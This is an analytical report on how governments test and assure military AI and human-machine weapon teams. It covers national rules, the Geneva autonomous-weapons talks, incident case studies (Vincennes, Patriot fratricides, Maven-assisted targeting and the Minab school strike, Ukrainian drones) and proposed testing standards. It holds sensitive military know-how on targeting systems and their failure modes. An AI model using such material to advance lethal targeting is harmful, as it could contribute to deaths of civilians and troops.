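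Australia described its method to other governments in 2019 as a "system of control". The controls begin with legal review, design and testing, and continue through training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures to the assessment after an attack. No single control has to be perfect, since a later one may catch what an earlier one missed. This suits human-machine teams because it considers the crew's training and the machine's tests together. But the controls may fail together. Three checks that each miss one bad target in ten would let through one in a thousand if their misses were unrelated, but could let through one in ten if all three relied on the same misleading display.

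Hepworth, an Australian army officer, argued in a conference session that Helmer and colleagues summarised that prescriptive rules about inputs may not suit something as changeable as AI. He would judge systems by whether they achieve the desired results within legal and ethical limits. That seems sensible, though someone would still have to decide how often a system must do so.

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 rests on six principles, including reliability, explainability and traceability. According to Callahan, the strategy also aims to bring all AI systems under a verifiable framework of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and the alliance's innovation accelerator has a network of test centres. The strategy's public summary contains no pass mark. In 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible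 AI, but NATO doesn't approve its members' weapons, so a certificate would be advisory unless governments chose to require it.

Less is public about China's requirements. In a 2021 position paper, China called for weapons to remain under human control, and in a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. The unacceptable kind is lethal, runs without human intervention from start to finish, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately and changes itself by learning in ways people don't expect. A weapon must have all five traits to be unacceptable, so the category may cover almost no weapons. The acceptable kind is reliable and stays under human control. China also has national military standards, but many are secret, and outsiders can't tell how much testing its forces require.

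| | Threshold | Who is responsible | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None | Responsible AI Senior Officers | Ethical risk assessment, with checks throughout the system's life |
| Australia | None | Different people at each stage | Controls from design to after the attack |
| NATO | None in the public summary | Each member state | Shared test centres and a planned certificate |
| China | None public | Nobody named in the two papers | General requirement of human control |

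These rules differ from the American ones more in emphasis than in substance. A British project can more easily find out whom it has to satisfy than what those people would require.

### Declarations and summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. They agree that military AI should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance within their well-defined uses". They also agree that states should check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning, much as the Pentagon's directive requires after updates. The declaration isn't legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

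Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have also addressed testing. The first, at The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action that favours thorough research, testing and assurance before armed forces adopt AI. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that mentions "rigorous testing and evaluation (T&E) protocols" but only commits states to discuss such measures further. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of principles that again included robust testing, but the United States and China did not.

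Helmer and colleagues summarised a session at the Seoul summit with an audience of diplomats, lawyers, policy specialists and testers. More than half agreed that human-centred testing means trying AI systems with human operators, in their intended setting, before use. But more people rejected than accepted the idea that it means measuring human performance. The summary doesn't explain why, and the wording of the question may have confused people. If those who rejected the idea meant it, they wanted operators to take part in tests without being scored, which would reveal little about how often operators catch mistakes.

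The United Nations General Assembly has also passed resolutions, including one in December 2024 on AI in the military domain. That resolution affirms that international law applies at every stage of a system's life, including testing. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and this one contains no pass-or-fail requirement for testing.

### The Geneva talks

The talks with the best chance of producing binding rules take place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

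The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) said that states should test their weapons, including with realistic simulations, so that commanders and operators understand what the weapons can and can't do. It also said that states should take measures against automation bias. The draft contained no success rate or number of trials, but testing what operators understand would at least involve them.

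A later draft also called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep these requirements, along with testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". It argues that the draft banned weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and that requiring predictability and reliability puts that ban into practice. This is probably the strongest legal case for testing, because without test data a commander has little basis for anticipating a weapon's effects.

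Delegates disagreed about the requirements in the last week. The chair had already dropped "explainable" when they reached the paragraph on 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Turkey wanted to qualify "predictable" with a word such as "adequately", arguing that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a learning system or a human operator. Pakistan replied that it wasn't asking for absolute predictability, but that people can't anticipate a weapon's effects unless its behaviour is predictable. Switzerland asked how a state could assess collateral damage if it couldn't predict what its weapon would do.

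Israel objected that nobody knew what precise standards the terms set, and supported an American suggestion to delete the whole sub-paragraph. A speaker from Nottingham University, who wanted stronger rules, had also complained that it was unclear what "adequately reliable" meant or what standard it required states to meet. The speaker proposed defining reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly. A later treaty could have set a number for that probability, though nobody in the debate suggested one.

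The American position seems at odds with the Pentagon's own principles for AI, which include reliability and traceability, as do NATO's. The delegation did offer to work on the concepts if they stayed in the text, and it wanted the text to tie testing and similar measures more closely to compliance with the law of war. The US was most likely concerned that words agreed in Geneva might end up in a treaty, whereas it can revise its own principles whenever it likes.

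The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed all four terms (predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability) and references to design and development. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. Testing is not among the cuts it lists, but without reliability or predictability it is less clear what a test is supposed to establish.

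The report defines the weapons it covers as those that can identify, select and engage a target, with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A team in which a person approves every target therefore seems to fall outside this definition, however quick the approval. The chair added that an operator who picks out a particular enemy formation has selected a "specific group of targets", but one who gives the machine only a category of target has not. The Pentagon's directive makes a very similar distinction.

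The definition may be wider than governments intended. Earlier drafts described weapons and components that were "functionally integrated", while the adopted text describes a combination "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could cover loose networks of sensors, software and weapons. In such a network, one drone may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and the roles can change between attacks. Equipment that isn't a weapon might then need an Article 36 review because it could contribute to an attack. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, reviewers would have to judge combinations that nobody can list in advance, a problem testers already have with test coverage.

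By then 76 states supported negotiations on a treaty, and 70 of them were parties to the convention. That is a majority, but the convention decides by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. Even if the talks succeed, they are unlikely to set a binding amount of testing, since none of the proposals under discussion contained one.

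### Why states resist a common number

One reason is secrecy. If an air force published the success rate it required in fog, an enemy would learn something from the figure and far more from the test results behind it. Companies also have secrets. On the last day of the experts' talks, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data. The December draft only encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, and it allowed for national security and commercial restrictions.

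States also differ in how much risk they can accept. At 50 trials a week, 59 trials take just over a week and 299 take six. A country at peace loses little by waiting the extra five weeks, but a country under nightly drone attack might lose many people in that time. The second country could reasonably field a counter-drone gun after only 59 trials, and would not want a treaty drafted by countries at peace to forbid it. Armed forces are also organised around different concepts. Russia, for example, asked the Geneva group to remove a reference to rules of engagement because its forces don't use the term and put such matters in other documents.

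States also fear that they would be the only ones to honour a common number of required trials. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't easily see how many trials a piece of software has passed, or whether testers ran them all in good weather. A state that complied might field its weapons later than a rival that only claimed to. This worry is reasonable, but it is more persuasive against a ban than against a testing standard, because a ban takes away whatever the weapon could do, while proper testing makes an army less likely to shoot its own troops.

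Even without these problems, politics can be an obstacle. Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who spoke at the same Seoul session as Hepworth, warned that governments may judge a testing standard less by its content than by who helped to write it. He expects something similar inside armed forces, where the side that wins will determine which standard survives.

### What allies could share

The case for cooperation is much stronger within an alliance, where the members expect to fight alongside each other's machines. Suppose five allies fly the same drone with the same software, and each has time for 60 trials. If all 60 succeed, a country on its own can show a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. If the five pool their results and none has a failure, their 300 successes would show a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, without any country running an extra trial. They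 would also have tested more crews from more varied backgrounds, which tests of human-machine teams usually lack.

To do this, the allies would need to use the same software version and count failures in the same way. They would also have to record how they trained their crews, since a pooled result could hide poor performance by one country's operators. NATO members already agree on standards for rifle ammunition so that one army can fire another's cartridges, but a human-machine team is harder to standardize than a cartridge because its performance depends on the crew.

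Allies also need to know about each other's errors when their systems are connected. In the coalition scenario that Richard and colleagues describe, several national AI systems feed a shared one. If five national systems are each right 95% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and the shared picture is right only when all five are, that picture will be right about 77% of the time. Every country could meet its own standard, and no single country's tests would reveal the combined error rate.

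None of this requires a common threshold. One ally could accept the 300 pooled trials as enough, while another could ask for more before letting its pilots fly with the drone. Harjani thinks complete interoperability is unrealistic and proposes that armed forces work from the most widely accepted existing standards. Hepworth wants them to share performance data to build confidence in each other's systems. The most useful data would cover the conditions in which a system fails, but those are the results its owner has most reason to keep secret, even from allies.

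## What have deployed systems shown about gaps in testing?

When a military system kills the wrong people, a government sometimes has to explain in public how it happened. These inquiries are some of the best evidence on how human-machine teams behave outside the test range, but they are a biased sample, because nobody holds an inquiry into an engagement that went well and armed forces seldom publicise near misses. An inquiry can prove that a chain of errors is possible, but not how often it occurs or how many trials would have exposed it. The report could be identical whether a crew would fire on an airliner once in ten encounters or once in ten thousand.

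### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that uses a powerful radar and computers to track aircraft and guide missiles. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed an F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

The Navy had tested Aegis at a land site in New Jersey and at sea against target drones. Some members of Congress complained that the first sea trials, in 1983, were too easy, and the Navy held more the following year. These trials mainly tested whether Aegis could detect, track and hit attackers. An airliner flying towards a warship is a different problem, because the right response is not to fire.

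Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American inquiry, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily within a civilian air route and transmitting a civilian code. Yet crew members reported that the plane was descending and picking up speed, and one reported a military code. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part.

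The design made these mistakes easier. The captain's large screens showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude. To tell whether it was climbing, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. The operator who reported the military code had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Later analysts suspected that a change in track numbers also contributed. The system had given the airliner's track a new number, and the old number went to a distant American aircraft that really was descending. An engineer who checked each of these features separately could have found that it met its specification.

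Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, calculated that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides nearby, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. His crew wasn't in a gun battle, so the comparison isn't fair, but his judgment suggests that the mistake wasn't inevitable. The Pentagon's published report also did not disclose that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, which Crowe acknowledged in 1992.

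More missile firings would not have revealed the problem. Exercises in which tired crews had to identify airliners during a surface battle might have, but only if enough crews took part. Suppose one crew in 50 would make this mistake. If ten crews each did the exercise once, testers would have an 18% chance of seeing it, and they would need 149 crews for a 95% chance. Even if they saw it, they might dismiss it as operator error, much as Fogarty could say that the system had worked. Helmer and colleagues propose counting the crew as part of the system, and by that definition the system failed.

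Testers could still have learned something useful from a few crews, because crews can struggle to tell whether an aircraft is climbing even in a test that doesn't end in a shootdown. In 1990 the Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, in which command teams worked through ambiguous encounters in simulators. It could have run similar exercises before 1988. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization also found that the American warships had no equipment for listening to civilian air traffic control, apart from the emergency frequency. One rehearsal near a busy airport would probably have revealed this gap without any need for statistics.

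### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board, an expert panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and a probable ninth.

Patriot missiles also hit two friendly aircraft. In March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system misclassified it as a missile that homes in on radars. In April, after the system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, Patriots shot it down and killed its pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt.

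A British board of inquiry into the Tornado reported in 2004 that Patriot's criteria for recognising a radar-homing missile were too broad, because they had to cover many types of missile that Iraq might not own. The crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. Their battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so they could not easily check with headquarters. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their procedures.

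More testing alone may not have prevented this, because the Defense Science Board's findings, summarised in 2005, suggest that part of the problem was already known. The electronic identification of friendly aircraft had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises beforehand, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, similarly concluded that operational tests had revealed mistakes in how the system's software classified aircraft, but that the Army and the developers did not deal with them.

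The board also criticised the way crews used the system. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people would react too slowly, but in 2003 many friendly aircraft were flying and Iraq fired few missiles. The board wanted operators to have more control.

Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains why giving operators control might not be enough. An operator who has the authority to stop the missile but no basis for doubting the system's classification provides little protection. The Army had assumed that it could train operators less because the machine did most of the work. Hawley argues the reverse, because a person supervising an automatic system has to know when it is likely to be wrong, and that takes more expertise than following its instructions. Neither routine drills nor long,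 uneventful shifts build this expertise.

The F/A-18 case also involved a setting that was safe only in combination with another. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that after the Tornado was lost, crews kept their launchers on standby so they could not fire. When a ballistic missile appeared to be incoming, a commander ordered the launchers made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. Testing the standby setting and automatic mode separately would not have exposed the problem, but a crew rehearsing the new procedure in a simulator might have found it in an afternoon.

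Unlike most accidents, the Patriot shootdowns can be expressed as a rough rate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while some 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the system shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. By the zero-failure rule, testers would need around 61,500 sorties without a shootdown to demonstrate a lower rate at 95% confidence, about 1.5 times as many as in the whole campaign. The estimated rate is uncertain because it comes from only two events and many of the sorties never went near a Patriot. Testers could not realistically have measured the rate beforehand, but they could have searched for causes of such shootdowns, for instance by playing recorded tracks of friendly aircraft through the software as if their transponders had failed.

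### Maven in the war with Iran

In the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the Maven Smart System recommended attacks but did not fire anything. Palantir built the system, which grew out of the footage-sorting project of 2017. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture, then suggested targets, weapons and the units best placed to attack. Since late 2024 it had also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which commanders could use to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance.

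Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the combination to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days and said all were legitimate. These figures don't show how many targets the software found and how many were already on older lists.

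A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but without the number of reviewers, that pace alone doesn't show that the reviews were rushed. Twenty reviewers working in parallel around the clock could spend nearly half an hour on each target, and analysts may have checked many of the targets before the war.

The public results of earlier Maven trials mostly concern speed or the machine's own accuracy. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven in exercises could match the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The same year, Bloomberg reported that soldiers in that corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Developers have probably improved the vision software since then. Neither result measures how often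 an analyst using Maven catches a bad target.

There appear to be no public test results for Maven with Claude. The Pentagon may have run such tests in secret, but the 2024 operational-testing manual excluded generative AI and would not have required any particular kind of test. Kane and Chaudhry contend that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate these models has fallen behind its adoption of them, even as it aims to deploy new ones within 30 days of release. In May 2026 it increased the number of companies cleared to supply AI for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. Klare reports that the Pentagon has also barred Anthropic and recruited other companies to replace it. What crews learned about Claude's weaknesses during the campaign may not apply to the models that replace it.

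### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Most of the dead were children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, but *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, found that there was still no complete list of victims and that nobody had established how many munitions hit the building.

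The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. The Associated Press concluded that at least one did, and the New York Times reported that American investigators had reached the same conclusion. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible. The commander of Central Command later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had still not released them by late September.

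The most detailed official finding comes from outside the United States. In September a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the missile was not meant for the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. It did not establish that whoever aimed at the building knew it was a school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the attack was a war crime, a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

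Accounts of how the school became a target are less certain because they rely on anonymous officials, but they agree that the main cause was old intelligence. The building had once belonged to the military compound. By 2016, satellite images showed that a fence separated the two and that the school had its own entrance, but American databases still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noted the changes in 2019, but that the systems involved did not share information and nobody saw the note. Three sources told CNN that officials had also bypassed the targeting software's repeated warnings that old intelligence needed rechecking. They did so for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). One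 of the sources added that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes, but its findings never reached the database.

No official inquiry is publicly known to have blamed AI for the strike. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers and others familiar with the campaign say that the compound had probably been on a list people had compiled over decades, and that AI mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets. According to Klare, however, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school had gone onto an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, though he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Outsiders can't determine that role until the Pentagon publishes its investigation.

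The case is still relevant to testing because the reported faults would be easy to miss in a test of the software. If testers had checked Maven's recommendations against the military's own database, which listed the school as a military site, a recommendation to strike it would have counted as correct. To find the error, testers would have needed a separate, more recent source, such as new satellite images or an Iranian business directory that reportedly listed the school.

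If CNN's sources are right, a test of the alerts might also have gone well, because the alerts appeared as intended and people overrode them. To find the weakness, testers would have had to plant out-of-date entries in a long target list, give it to the usual reviewers at a wartime pace and count how many got through. Even a good result might not be reassuring at this scale. If, to use invented percentages, 1% of 13,000 entries were out of date and reviewers caught 90% of them, 13 would remain. Nobody has published the real percentages, and one well-known error among 13,000 targets doesn't give an error rate, because there is no public count of the others. A test also can't prevent officials from dropping a check once the war begins, though it could have shown them the risk of doing so.

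Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their warning is consistent with the laboratory evidence on automation bias, but it concerns AI-assisted decisions in general and is not a finding about Minab.

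Central Command has since changed its software and procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the underlying databases. The command has also strengthened the final review of planned targets. More warnings may help, but if officials ignored the old ones because they were in a hurry, they could ignore the new ones too. Measuring how reviewers respond to the warnings would show whether they help, but no such results are public.

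### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's experience since 2022 is the best argument for fielding a system early and correcting it in use. Its armed forces send new drones to the front after relatively brief checks, and units report faults directly to the manufacturers, who can change a radio or issue an update within weeks. Russian jamming changes almost as quickly, so a drone that spent two years in trials could be obsolete before anyone used it.

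Skydio, an American company that already supplied small reconnaissance drones to the US Army, sent hundreds of them to Ukraine, where jamming caused many to fly off course or disappear. The company's staff made 17 trips to Ukraine to collect complaints, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024, and built a new model that switches radio frequencies and can navigate without satellite signals. Ukraine then asked for thousands. Most of this is the company's own account, and Ukraine's request doesn't show how well the new drones work. But the earlier drones were vulnerable to jamming, and previous tests had not led the company to fix that.

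Jamming often cuts the pilot's connection to an attack drone over the last stretch of its flight. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that software which steers the drone over that stretch raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit would need on average five to ten drones per successful attack without the software and fewer than two with it. These numbers come from people who build and fly the drones, not from a controlled trial, and pilots may choose easier targets for the new equipment. Still, the difference is large enough that the software probably caused some of it.

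Correction in use works for Ukraine's small attack drones because failures are frequent, and most are visible and cheap. The Royal United Services Institute, a London research organisation, estimated in 2025 that 60–80% of these drones failed to reach their targets. A failure usually costs a few hundred dollars, and the pilot often sees it on the screen. If a change to the radio doubled the success rate from 20% to 40%, a unit would need about 80 flights with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A busy unit could complete those flights in days. By comparison, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in a campaign of 41,000 sorties, and each shootdown killed people.

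Even in Ukraine, the feedback is much better for some errors than for others. It is obvious when a drone misses a tank, but a video of a drone hitting a civilian van may look like a success. Ukraine also awards units points, which they can exchange for more drones, for hits they can confirm on video. This is useful for learning what destroys enemy equipment, but it gives nobody a reason to search the recordings for mistaken targets. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

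The evidence from Ukraine has the opposite selection bias, toward successes, because companies and ministries publicise the designs that survived while units quietly abandon the rest. There is also no public count of soldiers who died because a drone they depended on didn't work. So the evidence supports fielding cheap drones early when jamming is heavy and a pilot can see most of the failures. It gives much weaker support for fielding software that compiles target lists early, because an error may stay hidden in a database for ten years and then lead to a strike that kills many children at a school.

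## What could a standard for sufficient testing look like?

Proposals for a standard for sufficient testing differ mainly in what they require: a number, a comparison with people, a licence for each task, a written argument, a gradual release, or a device that limits the damage. An armed ground robot with human supervisors is a convenient example for comparing them because the US Army built one and published its trial scores.

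*US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes a week in October 2018 when a crew of soldiers and a crew of marines became the first troops to operate a robot called Wingman. The robot was a Humvee with a remotely operated machine gun and software that could drive it from one waypoint to the next. Five people rode in a second Humvee. One steered the robot, and another aimed its gun through a camera and fired once the commander had approved the target. Each run had seven engagements, each worth up to 100 points.

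| Run | Soldiers' score | Marines' score |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October, no ammunition | 519 | 477 |
| 23 October, live ammunition | 306 | 178 |
| 24 October, blanks | 655 | 543 |
| 24 October, no ammunition | 672 | 516 |
| 24 October, no ammunition | 683 | 601 |
| 25 October, no ammunition | 677 | 579 |
| 25 October, live ammunition | 563 | 327 |

Both crews did much worse with live ammunition, even on the same day. Some of the faults were dangerous. In one engagement the gun kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch, and in another it fired at too high an angle, so the crew had to cease fire. But this was an early prototype without the software meant to help the gunner aim. The Army held the event to collect feedback, not to decide whether to field the robot.

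### A limit for each kind of harm

The most direct standard would set a maximum failure rate for each kind of harm, with stricter limits for worse harms. Industry already does this for safety equipment. IEC 61508, an international standard, sorts safety functions into four levels, each permitting a tenth as many failures as the level below. At the strictest level, a rarely used function must fail less than once in every 10,000 uses. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but doesn't specify any.

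For Wingman, an army might choose limits like these. The rates are invented, and the last column comes from the zero-failure rule.

| Harm | Highest acceptable rate | Confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot gets stuck or loses contact | 1 in 10 missions | 90% | 22 |
| Crew fires at the wrong target | 1 in 100 engagements | 95% | 299 |
| Gun fires without a command | 1 in 1,000 engagements | 95% | 2,995 |

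The 299 engagements are harder to complete than the trigger circuit tests, even though there are fewer of them, because they need many real crews. Engineers can operate a trigger circuit thousands of times on a bench without a crew, though they would also have to check it on a moving vehicle.

A limit on the fault rate can rule out bad systems even when it is too strict for any feasible test to confirm that a system meets it, because ruling a system out takes much less evidence. The two crews' live runs included 28 engagements, and in one of them the gun kept firing. That one event shows, with 95% confidence, that the fault occurred more often than once in 550 engagements. A limit of one in 1,000 would have ruled out the vehicle within a week, and the count would have restarted after a repair.

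### At least as good as people without the machine

A standard could use a human baseline, requiring the team to do at least as well as people who do the same job without the machine. This avoids having to choose an absolute number. The Department of Defense recommends using existing standards for human operators as benchmarks for autonomous systems, although its tools for doing so were still in development in September 2025.

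Wingman's developers had the same idea years earlier. They planned to put the robot through Scout Gunnery Table VI, a shooting course that crews of ordinary combat vehicles generally have to pass every year before live-fire training or deployment (Udvare, *Wingman is first step toward weaponized robotics*, 2018). The course has ten engagements with 16 targets, and crews need 700 out of 1,000 points. *On Its Own* (U.S. Army Acquisition Support Center, 2018) notes that there is already plenty of data on how crewed vehicles perform on it.

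The pass mark would be 490 if scaled down to seven engagements. Wingman's crews reached it in nine of their ten runs with blanks or no ammunition, but in only one of their four runs with live ammunition.

Showing that a team matches ordinary crews takes more evidence than showing that it reaches a pass mark. Suppose ordinary crews succeed in 90% of engagements, and the Army would reject a team that succeeded in only 85%. Suppose also that testers want a 5% chance of accepting a team that bad and an 80% chance of accepting one as good as the ordinary crews. They would need about 280 engagements, and more if a few crews did all the shooting.

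The main problem is that a test for people leaves out what people can be trusted to know. Sparrow and colleagues point out that human training and common sense prevent many failures that testers must check for explicitly in a machine. A gunner who can hit a silhouette of an infantryman will probably also recognise a man with his hands up, but a machine that picks its own targets could get the same score without being able to recognise him.

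Even if a machine beats people at a task, they may not be able to work with it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* gives an example from Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, moved a dogfighting AI from a simulator, where it had easily beaten a human pilot, to a real aircraft with a test pilot on board. The test pilots switched the AI off in response to many of the new manoeuvres that had impressed its developers.

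An army could deal with much of this by adding events to the course that matter only for a machine, such as a frozen video feed or a lost radio link. Wingman's crews experienced both by accident. The comparison should also include the army's own losses. Troops who make first contact with an enemy often suffer the highest casualties, so a robot that shoots slightly worse than a crewed vehicle might still be the better choice if it goes ahead of the troops.

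### A licence for each task

Some testers would approve machines for duties gradually, as armies do with new soldiers. The Department of Defense suggests task-based certification, in which testers would judge whether a system can do particular mission tasks, approve it for those, and add others as it improves. The system could then be useful before it is ready for its most dangerous job.

In *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020), Porter, McAnally and colleagues at IDA develop the idea in more detail, using the training of doctors as their model. A junior doctor starts with low-risk procedures under close supervision, while senior doctors ask what she would do in harder cases. As her answers and her work prove reliable, she gets riskier tasks and less supervision. Porter and colleagues recommend this approach for machines that are too dangerous to test fully in live trials and too complicated to simulate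 convincingly.

For the robot, the licences might come in this order:

1. Scout with the gun unloaded.
2. Fire while stationary, with a person choosing each target and pulling the trigger.
3. Fire on the move, with the same human control.
4. Propose targets for a person to approve.

The Army did something similar on a small scale in 2018. Its test command issued a safety memo forbidding live fire on the move, so the crews chocked the robot's wheels before loading the gun.

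Porter and colleagues also suggest a way to collect evidence for the next licence. While the robot does its permitted tasks, it records "shadow" decisions, meaning what it would have done if allowed to do more. A robot licensed only to scout could record every target it would have proposed. If 20 robots each recorded ten proposals a day, they would reach 2,995 proposals in 15 days. But people would still have to find out what each target really was, which could take much longer. Shadow decisions also provide little evidence about the team, because nobody has to accept or reject them under pressure.

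The comparison with doctors has two serious problems. One bad doctor harms her own patients, whereas a fault in one robot is probably present in every robot with the same software. A doctor who can treat adults also knows something about treating children, while a vision system that works in a forest may fail in a town. Porter and colleagues' method partly addresses the first problem. If all the robots share the same software, testers can combine their records, and the army can withdraw the whole fleet's licence as soon as a fault appears in one robot. Because of the second problem, licences have to be narrow. A licence to fire in open country shouldn't cover streets until someone has tested the robot there.

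### A reviewed argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Its writers start with a broad claim, such as "the robot is safe to use on this kind of mission", and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. They also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and explain how they have dealt with each one.

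The most developed Pentagon proposal is *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the department's AI office. In their process, developers first write down their claims, the evidence they will need and how reviewers will decide whether to accept it. They then test and improve the system until the reviewers accept the main claim. After fielding the system, they monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears. Kapusta and colleagues set no acceptable level of performance or risk, and they leave the choice of test methods to the developers.

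One claim about Wingman might be that the gun fires only when the gunner intends it to. That depends on smaller claims, such as that releasing the safety switch stops the gun, that losing the radio link also stops it, and that the gunner always knows whether the weapon is armed. The first of these was false on 25 October, when releasing the safety switch did not stop the gun.

A less obvious problem arose because the developers had not expected gunners to disarm the weapon after each engagement, as they normally do. If a gunner disarmed Wingman's gun and then pressed the switch on the grip, the barrel tilted upwards while the camera stayed level, and his picture jumped each time he switched between armed and disarmed. The gun was working as designed. If the developers had written an assurance case that included the assumption "gunners keep the weapon armed between targets", any gunner who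 read it could have corrected them before anyone went to the range.

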